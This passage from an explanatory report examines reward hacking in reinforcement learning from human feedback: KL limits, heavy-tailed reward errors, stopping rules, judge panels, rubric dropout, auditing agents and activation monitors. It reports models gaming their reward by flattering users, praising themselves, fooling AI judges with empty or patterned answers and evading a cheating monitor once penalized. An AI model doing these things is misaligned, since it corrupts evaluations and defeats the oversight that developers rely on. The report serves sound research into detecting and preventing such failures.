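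Real training runs often go further than 3 nats. With a limit of 10 nats, roughly where OpenAI saw true quality begin to fall, any behavior that starts in more than 1 in 22,000 answers can spread to all of them, because the natural log of 22,000 is about 10. At the 14 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' less optimized final summarizer, the threshold is about 1 in 1.2 million. Best-of-n also loses most of its advantage by 10 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 60,000 drafts. A behavior that starts in 1 in 10,000 drafts can then appear in 99.8% of the chosen answers.

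Developers also usually average the KL divergence over prompts. An average of 3 nats would allow a divergence of 300 nats on 1% of prompts if the model stayed the same on the rest. The best-of-n bound, however, holds for each prompt separately.

All these figures are upper limits, and a behavior approaches them only if the proxy strongly favors it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) suggests that the gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning may often be small in practice. It derives the highest reward that any method can achieve at each KL divergence, and best-of-n came close to that maximum throughout its experiments. Developers who used best-of-n there would have given up little reward for the stronger guarantee. The methods differ most when a few rare answers score far above all others, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the drafts, while reinforcement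 learning responds to the size of the score.

### Why common faults get through

Flattery usually occurs in more than 1 in 10,000 responses, even before preference training. If a behavior starts at a rate of 20%, limiting its increase to a factor of 64 doesn't restrict it. Best-of-4 sampling can raise that rate to 59%, and best-of-16 can raise it to 97%.

A tight enough limit could in principle reliably control flattery, but it would also rule out nearly all of the training that makes the model useful. To guarantee that flattery stays below 30%, developers would have to keep the KL divergence under about 0.03 nats, and just choosing the better of two drafts can produce a divergence of 0.19 nats.

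The KL divergence may also rise very little as a common behavior takes over. Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers have often treated as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the proxy scores the second higher. With n = 64, best-of-n returns the second answer almost every time, and the formula gives 3.17 nats. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, so a developer who set a limit of 1 nat would never reach it.

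Quantilizers rely on a related assumption. *When to use quantilization* explains that a teacher may forget to include some possible failures in the reward, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for mistakes like crashing a car. Flattery breaks the assumption because people often flatter each other and tend to reward flattery.

### When the proxy makes enormous errors

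A KL limit offers even less protection if the proxy occasionally gives a score that is far too high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy score U as true quality V plus an error X, and considers how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t above zero. Stock market returns are a familiar example. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal, that chance shrinks at least as fast as some exponential.

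Their main theorem covers proxy scores that are heavy-tailed under the starting model. For any target score and any KL divergence limit above zero, some model reaches the target while staying within the limit.

For example, suppose an answer's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers and average 1,500. A model that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A model that produces scores above 100,000 in 0.01% of its answers gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats. Exploiting rarer and more extreme errors therefore takes less KL divergence.

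If true quality is light-tailed, a KL divergence that small can hardly change its average. The model gets an excellent score but stays about as good as it was before training. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although in their theorem training only fails to improve the average answer and doesn't make it much worse.

By contrast, if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty, so stopping early would only do harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure, and that long tails make optimization more likely to backfire.

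To see which kind of error real reward models make, Kwa and colleagues tested two public ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, whereas the exploit in the theorem raises the score a lot with little divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models may behave differently.

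These findings are puzzling because Gao and colleagues saw quality fall during optimization. Under the theorem for independent errors, this shouldn't happen if reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because errors are not independent of quality. For example, suppose the proxy scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go to mediocre answers whose errors raise their scores, and true quality will stop improving even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

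The heavy-tail theorem shows that a bad model exists within the limit, but it doesn't show that training will find it. If a particular kind of answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, a run with 256,000 episodes, like InstructGPT's, has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of producing it, and reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model never writes. Training might still reach such answers gradually, through less extreme ones that also score well. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary penalty, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap. Once the model reaches the cap, it can keep raising its score only through tradeoffs, and making its rare exploits more extreme may raise the score more than keeping its other answers good.

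Developers can remove this danger by capping the reward, but a cap is a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For instance, a capped reward gives a trading system no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### A stopping rule based on an angle

The limits discussed so far don't depend on how accurate the proxy is. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a stopping point from an estimate of the proxy's accuracy. Their rule doesn't require anyone to observe true quality during training.

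The analysis covers problems with a finite number of situations, or states, and actions. An agent's behavior is described by a list of numbers, one for each state and action, recording how often the agent takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each number by the reward for taking that action in that state, then adding the results, gives the agent's total reward. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of behaviors, and an agent earns more by moving further in that direction.

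θ is the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward, after removing any differences that can't affect which behavior is better. At 0° the two rewards rank every behavior the same way, and at 90° moving straight along the proxy's direction gains no true reward.

The possible behaviors form a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. Training starts inside it and moves straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as θ is below 90°. Eventually it reaches a face, where an action's frequency is zero and cannot fall further. Training must then follow the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so this risk increases as training continues.

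The stopping rule works as follows:

1. Choose an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward.
2. At each step, divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance that the behavior moved.
3. Compare this with the gain per unit of distance from moving straight along the proxy's direction.
4. Stop before the ratio falls below sin θ.

The ratio in step 3 is the cosine of φ, the angle between the path and the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward's direction lies on the far side of the proxy's, at an angle of φ + θ from the path. The true reward then starts to fall when φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently when cos φ falls below sin θ. For θ of 30° or 60°, training has to stop once a step gains less than 50% or 87%, respectively, of what a step straight along the proxy's direction would gain.

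If θ is large enough, true reward never falls before training stops. If the gains also diminish steadily during training, which the team expects to be roughly true of most methods, no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid or avoiding a cliff. They varied the tasks and the accuracy of the proxy to get 30,400 data points. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used. However, the rule reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the task, and the loss was smaller when the proxy was accurate. In the four-fifths of experiments where true reward would not have fallen without the rule, stopping early could only reduce it. The team recommends the method mainly when avoiding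 a decline is essential.

### Too early, or not early enough

When the team summarized the paper on an online forum, one commenter guessed that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. The commenter imagined an agent that plays a Mario game and earns a point for every step to the right. At first, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit than pressing buttons at random. A rule that protects against every possible true reward has to cover one that favors falling into pits. That reward starts to decline when the agent learns to jump, so training would have to stop before Mario cleared the first obstacle.

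Another participant replied that the angle rules out rewards so opposed to the proxy. Across all possible behavior, a reward for falling into pits is far from a reward for moving right, so a developer with a reasonable θ can ignore it. This answers the extreme version of the objection, but the measured losses of up to 44% support a milder version, since they come from simple tasks where the researchers knew both rewards and could calculate the angle between them.

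A different critic argued that the rule assumes away the real problem. In a well-known story, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead snakes to reduce the number of wild ones, and people began breeding snakes. Before the bounty, dead snakes were a good measure of success. The measure failed because people found a way to produce dead snakes that had nothing to do with reducing the wild population, not because it had been slightly inaccurate all along.

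One of the researchers largely accepted this. The angle they use to compare rewards gives equal weight to every state and action, including those that rarely occur before training, so two rewards can agree on nearly everything people have seen and still be separated by a large angle. The guarantee would hold for the snake bounty if officials used the true angle, but they would have estimated a much smaller one from their records. If θ is too small, true reward can fall as much as it would with no stopping rule.

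The rule would also be hard to apply to a chatbot, because there are so many possible conversations that developers could only estimate how far its behavior had moved. Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning on language models follows anything like the path in the team's geometric picture.

### Who sets the limit

Somebody has to choose the number in any fixed limit, and that choice can bring back the blind spots the limit was supposed to avoid. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ, the angle between the proxy and true reward, from an expensive measure of true reward such as expert judgment. Suppose the proxy is 20° from the experts' judgment, but the experts overrate flattery and their judgment is 30° from true quality. The proxy could then be up to 50° from true quality. Using the 20° estimate, the developer would train until the gain per unit of distance fell to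 34% of a straight step's, but at 50° the guarantee ends when it falls to 77%.

KL limits have the same weakness. A company might notice that users' ratings of its last few models peaked at about 16 nats and adopt that as its standard limit. The limit would carry over the errors in those ratings, even if the company no longer used ratings to decide when to stop. In the earlier toy model, an evaluator who misses half the damage would stop at exactly that point, where the whole gain from training has been lost.

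A fixed limit does let developers add a safety margin, however. If the company halves its limit to 8 nats, in the toy model it keeps 83% of the best possible gain instead of none. If the evaluators had been right, with the true peak at 4 nats, halving the limit to 2 would have given up only 9% of the gain. A margin therefore protects against evaluators who miss part of the damage while giving up little gain if they are right, at least where the curve has this shape. It protects less against a fault like flattery that can grow from the first update.

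Simpler limits still need tuning. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a variant of best-of-n with one adjustable number, which developers still have to choose. The variant stays within 0.007 nats of the lowest KL divergence possible for the same reward. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer version of best-of-n on models that control robots, which picks at random from 75 candidate actions with better odds for those that score higher. This helped modestly, but the best setting depended on what kind of errors the scorer made, and developers don't know that when errors go undetected.

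### Carrying a limit over to another model

A limit that worked for one model may not suit the next. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school math, using language models as judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Training used no KL penalty, so Wang could see how far each run went before the judge began to fail. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. A judge counts as fooled once its rate of accepting wrong answers has risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%.

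| Judge | Steps until fooled | Accuracy at step 0 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 13 | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 14 | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 17 | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 19 | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 49 | 33% | 33% |

A cap of 150 steps would have done no harm with the last judge but severe harm with the first. Both judges accepted more answers at the end than at the start, and by the end the OLMo judge accepted every answer.

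Measuring the limit in nats didn't solve the problem. The smaller model fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge at between 5.0 and 7.3 nats. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, didn't fool the 7-billion-parameter judge until between 13.5 and 15.8 nats in the two runs with this measurement. A 10-nat limit chosen for the second pair would have stopped training too late for the first.

With these judges, even a perfectly chosen limit would mostly have prevented losses rather than improved accuracy. Across all 12 pairs of model and judge, accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average at any checkpoint. The larger model did improve by 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead.

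The bounds suggest one reason why more capable models might need tighter limits. If a model uses a trick in 1 of 10,000 answers, best-of-64 keeps the trick's rate below 0.64%. If a more capable model uses the same trick in 1 of 100 answers, best-of-64 can raise the rate to 47%. A weaker model might almost never write the sort of text aimed at the judge that Liu and colleagues found.

Experiments don't show a consistent trend with model size, though. In Wang's study, the larger model took slightly longer to fool the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and model size made no clear difference with the 7-billion-parameter one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, reports that larger models hacked their reward less, although the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model under the best conditions. When Mahmoud and colleagues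 trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against their weak verifier, keeping a checkpoint from the end of training lowered the panel's score by between 0.45% and 1.81%. By that measure, a long run did little harm at any of the three sizes, but the measure shares the rubrics' blind spots. None of these studies included a model near today's frontier, so developers have little basis for assuming that an old limit will suit a much stronger model.

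### What stopping short costs

A strict limit also sacrifices capability, because developers now get much of their models' ability from reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute recent major gains in capability to greater spending on it and say the leading labs are focused on scaling it further.

The coding company Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it built Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model as before, and that training after pretraining took more computing power than pretraining itself. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor reports that 85% of the computing power went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an openly available model. A limit based on the first Composer would have prevented most of this training.

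The best amount of reinforcement learning may also grow with model size. In experiments with very small language models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the most efficient share of computing power to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. If this trend continues in larger models, a developer who kept the same limit for every model would forgo more of the benefit of reinforcement learning with each generation.

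Developers also can't always switch to best-of-n for its stronger guarantee. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that more reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it couldn't do before, no matter how much computing power it used when it was run. For such tasks, giving best-of-n more drafts to choose from doesn't help if none of them is right.

Much of this training rewards code that passes tests rather than answers that people like, so limits that make sense for human approval may not apply to it. But long runs of this kind have their own problems. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes some that the company found during training using monitoring agents, and says they show that reinforcement learning on this scale requires increasing care. Detecting these problems let Cursor keep the benefits of a long run, whereas a company relying on a fixed limit would have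 to give up measurable gains to avoid harm it couldn't detect.

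## Can another signal reveal what the evaluators miss?

Developers can use another signal to decide when to stop training if it falls when the usual evaluators' scores do not. This signal could come from a second judge, from results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, or from inside the training run or the model. Each source has exposed some faults in experiments, but each also shares some errors with the evaluators it is meant to correct.

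### Second judges and panels

Developers can get an inexpensive second signal by training another reward model on different preference data, as in Lambert's split-data check, but the two models still share any error that comes from the raters' common tastes. Suppose that between two checkpoints true quality falls by 2 points, the error specific to the first model grows by 4, and the shared error grows by 1. The first model's score rises by 3, but the second model's falls by 1, so developers can stop. If the shared error grows by 3 instead, both scores rise and developers get no warning.

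Developers can also combine several reward models into an *ensemble* and use their average or lowest score. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) states its conclusion in its title. Averaging cancels many of the errors specific to individual models but not the errors they share.

Language models used as judges share many errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of mistakes in automatically computed rewards. In one of these studies, a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes. By the standard formula, averaging n judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is worth averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the total above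 2.3. Developers therefore gain more by adding one judge that makes different errors than by adding a dozen similar ones. Statistical corrections for shared errors have had mixed results, and in one study they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

### A judge from another company

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a judge from another model family to look for different errors. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to benchmark questions separate from the training questions. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token, so it was too expensive to score every training answer but affordable for periodic checks.

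With the largest model, the scores from Claude and GPT-4o-mini on the medical benchmark both rose until about step 240. Claude's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On the science benchmark, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points between about step 200 and step 600. A developer who followed Claude's score could have avoided both declines.

The team argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose, because a fixed bias shifts a whole curve up or down without changing its direction. The team acknowledges that this argument fails if a judge's errors change along with the answers. For example, Claude might have started giving lower scores to a harmless new style. The decline was probably real, though, because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder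 lists, and every late science answer ran into the length limit. A rise in a second judge's scores is weaker evidence than a fall, because the judge may be becoming more lenient, as the gold judge did when Liu's assistants learned to fool it.

Both judges graded the benchmark answers by the same rubrics, which shared no criteria with the training rubrics. The difference between their scores therefore reveals criteria that GPT-4o-mini wrongly counted as met. By step 600, these made up more than 40% of all criteria. The difference can't reveal a fault that the benchmark's rubrics don't cover, and the self-internalization gap has a similar limitation.

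### Making shortcuts pay less

The same team also tried to slow the damage. *Rubric dropout* removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. A habit that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", then earns nothing for it on steps when that criterion is missing. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Best medical score | Average medical score, steps 400–600 | Best science score | Average science score, steps 400–600 |
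|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the later decline but made little difference to the peak. A developer who trained on the full science rubric and kept the checkpoint that Claude scored highest would have had a model about 10 points better than the late checkpoints trained with dropout. Dropout therefore helps most when developers have no reliable signal or respond to it late. The team ran almost every configuration only once, so small differences may not recur.

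Dropout is less effective when criteria are redundant, much as a panel is less effective when its judges are similar. If three criteria measure the same thing and training drops each independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised Claude's average late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

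### Scores that reflect results

Developers can avoid some of the judges' shared errors by measuring results directly. Zhang and colleagues base their EvalStop rule on what they call "world feedback". The term covers benchmarks and task-specific measures, but also how often a model wins on held-out preferences, which still measures opinion.

In the EvalStop simulations, 98% of the runs that EvalStop halted were overoptimizing, but every overoptimizing run had a falling score. If half of those runs had shown rising scores instead, EvalStop would have caught only about half of the overoptimizing runs, yet about 97% of its halts would still have been correct.

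The simulations are more informative about noise and timing. As the researchers made the scores noisier, the share of halts that were correct fell to 81% and the share of overoptimizing runs caught fell to 70%. Evaluating the model after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating it after every 30% saved less than 1%, because few runs had time for two falls in a row. All the training curves were synthetic, and the researchers say the main missing test is a replay of real training records.

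*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows, in an experiment with real models, how much the choice of score can matter. The researchers planted known biases in an AI judge, so that it added a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the score with and without the bonus to see when a model began to exploit the bonus.

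They then gave the trained models two further tests. IFBench contains instructions that a program can check, while an AI judge compares answers on Arena-Hard. These are the results for models with 4 billion parameters that had trained on instruction following:

| Bias planted in the training judge | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Favors certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Favors self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
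| Favors a certain format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The model that had learned to praise itself scored lowest on the checkable test of instruction following and highest on Arena-Hard, which is judged by an AI. The differences on Arena-Hard are small, but a developer choosing by that score would have picked this model.

### When the answer checker is wrong

Even when answers can be checked, checkers make mistakes, and different checkers make different kinds. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based math checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers, often because of formatting. Tests for computer programs tend to accept wrong answers instead. An automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

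Such errors do little harm to a stopping rule if their rates stay constant. Let a be the model's true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and g the share of correct answers that it rejects. The measured accuracy is

f + (1 − f − g)a

In one study in the review, a language model checking math answers had f = 33.6% and g = 16.2%, so 1 − f − g is about 0.5. If true accuracy fell by 10 points, measured accuracy would also fall, but only by about 5 points, which is harder to see.

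Measured accuracy can rise while true accuracy falls if training raises f, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. For example, if true accuracy falls from 70% to 60% while f rises from 33.6% to 50%, measured accuracy rises from 68.7% to 70.3%. Models can learn to fool a checker quickly. In another study in the review, a model learned to fool a judge with mostly empty answers, and the habit became fixed within about 170 steps. In a third, researchers periodically replaced a faulty checker with a perfect one during training. Using the perfect checker every 10 steps prevented some lasting failures, but preventing a complete collapse required using it every 2 steps. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty checker.

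These tests also miss behavior they weren't designed to measure. A math test won't reveal that an assistant has begun to flatter people who seek advice. OLMo 3 became more likely to echo users' opinions during the training stage that rewarded verifiable answers.

### Waiting for results after release

Some harm appears only when people act on what a model tells them. Evaluators who judge a response immediately share a source of error, because none of them know how things turned out. Waiting for the outcome removes it. The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues could tell the two chatbots apart only once they knew the outcome. A company could release a checkpoint to a small group, wait for the outcomes, and withdraw it if they were bad.

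Catching a problem after release protects people only if the harm can be reversed. OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier model in about a day, but a rollback doesn't undo what users did in the meantime. A shopper can return the wrong laptop, but a patient who skipped treatment because of false reassurance may not get another chance to be treated. Developers therefore need evidence about that kind of error before release.

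Detecting rare harm also requires large trials. If a model seriously harms 1 in 10,000 users each week, a one-week trial with 10,000 users has a 37% chance of producing no cases. A trial with 100,000 users would almost certainly produce some, but it would harm ten people on average. Someone would then have to connect those cases with the model, even though the people harmed may never have suspected its advice.

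Long delays make the signal less useful for choosing a checkpoint. If harm takes five years to appear, as it might with bad financial planning, the company will have replaced the model several times by then. The evidence could still improve later training, but it would arrive too late to stop the run that caused the problem.

### Auditing the training log

Developers can also search a training run's records for signs of trouble. Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent, an AI system that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores from each step. It has no access to the planted bonus or the score without that bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the change, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it began to spread.

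Reward hacking occurred in six of the team's eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The agent flagged all six. Its best version placed the start within 16 steps of the researchers' estimate in five runs and 82 steps after their estimate in the sixth. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. One answer that ends with a blessing may look harmless, but a reader who sees that almost every answer late in a run ends with one will suspect a flaw in the judge.

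The agent relies on this contrast, so it needs a log that extends past the start of the problem. It is therefore better suited to choosing which checkpoint to return to than to halting a run at the first sign of damage. Developers would waste some computing time but could still recover the earlier model.

The planted biases were easier to detect than many natural ones, because each run had only one and most rewarded something conspicuous, such as particular words or a fixed format. An agent can easily count the blessings in a set of answers, but to count false medical claims it must first recognize that they are false. The agent is also a language model, so it may share the judge's bias toward long answers that look thorough. The team scored the agent only on the six runs that went wrong, so the scores measure how well it finds hacking but not how often it would halt a healthy run.

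The experiment also gives a reason to start auditing early. Training exploited a bias sooner when the favored feature tended to appear in good answers from the start. The two self-praise runs, where the feature appeared mostly in worse answers, took more than 450 steps to go wrong, while the blessing run took 68. If this pattern holds more widely, the faults that appear first will often be the hardest to tell apart from good work.

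Simple statistics can also change when a run goes wrong. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, models trained on full rubrics wrote less varied answers late in training than those trained with dropout. But a drop in variety may only mean that a model has become more certain of the right answer, and Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on variety as a sign of healthy training.

### Unusual answers inside the reward model

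A reward model computes more than its final score, and Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use what it computes along the way. They train a reward model to compress each answer into a list of numbers that keeps whatever helps predict human preferences and discards the rest. Answers from the assistant before reinforcement learning form a cloud of points in this compressed space, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new answer at point h, the team calculates the squared *Mahalanobis distance*:

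(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This measures how far the answer lies from the center of the cloud, relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. If the cloud roughly follows a normal distribution, a standard formula gives the chance that one of the original assistant's answers would lie at least that far out. An answer counts as an outlier if that chance is below a threshold such as 1%. With that threshold, about 1% of the original assistant's own answers should count as outliers, and if the share rises well above 1% during training, that is a signal to stop.

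Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers consistently appeared as outliers, while normal answers stayed close to the cloud. However, the team used GPT-4 to label which answers were hacked and to judge whether their training methods had improved the assistants. The results show that the measure agrees well with GPT-4's labels, but a hacked answer that GPT-4 missed would have been labeled normal.

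The measure can also inherit errors from human raters. If raters like flattery, flattery helps predict their preferences, so the compressed space should represent it. But an answer is an outlier only if it differs from what the assistant wrote before. If the assistant already flattered people often, it could flatter them more without producing any outliers. The outlier share, like a limit on KL divergence, is therefore more likely to catch strange new behavior than faults that were already common. It may also raise a false alarm when an assistant learns something new and useful.

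### Reading the model's internal activity

Other tools examine the assistant's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it produces an answer. These tools could make very different errors from a judge because they don't depend on how convincing the answer looks. In principle, such a tool could show that a model had recognized a test or identified a claim as false, even if its answer gave no sign of this.

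The need for these tools is growing because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and toward tools that can improve safety within 18 months.

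Anthropic has found ways to translate a model's internal activity into text, and it already runs monitors based on these methods on its deployed models. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A developer could reasonably investigate a run when such a monitor raises an alarm, but shouldn't treat the lack of an alarm as sufficient reason to continue.

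These monitors may also share more errors with ordinary evaluators than their design suggests. Developers can only test a monitor on misbehavior they have already recognized, usually with the help of people or AI judges. Such tests can show that the monitor detects known kinds of cheating, but not that it would detect a fault nobody has noticed.

### How repeated use wears out a signal

Even a signal with unusual errors stays useful only while developers put little selection pressure on it. They apply the most pressure when they add it to the reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers found a pattern in a small model's activations that tracked cheating on programming tasks. When they reduced the reward for answers that showed the pattern, the cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. But training now favored any way of cheating that didn't produce the pattern, so a low reading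 became weaker evidence of honest work.

Using the signal only to choose when to stop is much safer than training on it, as Turner argued, because the signal then doesn't affect each training update. But developers rarely choose just once. They compare checkpoints, change the data, run training again and may build the next model on the checkpoint they chose. Each choice favors models whose scores on the signal are too high, as well as models that are better.

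Selection adds more error relative to quality when the candidates are similar in quality. Suppose that true quality and the test's errors vary independently among candidates and are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2 points and 1 point. Keeping the highest-scoring of 10 candidates raises expected quality by 0.06 points and the expected error by 1.5. Keeping the highest-scoring of 100 raises them by 0.10 and 2.5. A fresh set of questions removes the error if it is only noise, but if it comes from a behavior that the test overrates, such as flattery, the chosen model actually has more of that behavior.

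How developers respond to a failed test matters even more. Suppose half of all training runs produce a hidden flaw, and a test catches 80% of flawed runs when they are first tested and never flags a sound one. If a company abandons a project whenever the test fails, it releases a flawed model in 10% of its projects. If it starts again with a new design until one passes, the figure rises to about 17%. If it only adjusts each failing run until the symptom disappears, leaving the flaw in place, every flawed run eventually passes and the figure is 50%.

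Repairing the evaluator restores some of its value, but developers may have to keep repairing it. In another study from Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers retrained judges to reject the meaningless phrases that had fooled them. This prevented the collapses seen in earlier runs, but a new search found other phrases that made the repaired judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when models and evaluators adapt to each other in this way, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

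Developers can keep signals informative for longer by using easily collected ones for frequent checks and saving at least one different signal for the final candidate. If that candidate fails, they have found a problem the frequent checks missed. But if they then revise the model and run the same final test again, they are using that test to guide development too, and will need a new one to learn as much about the revised model.
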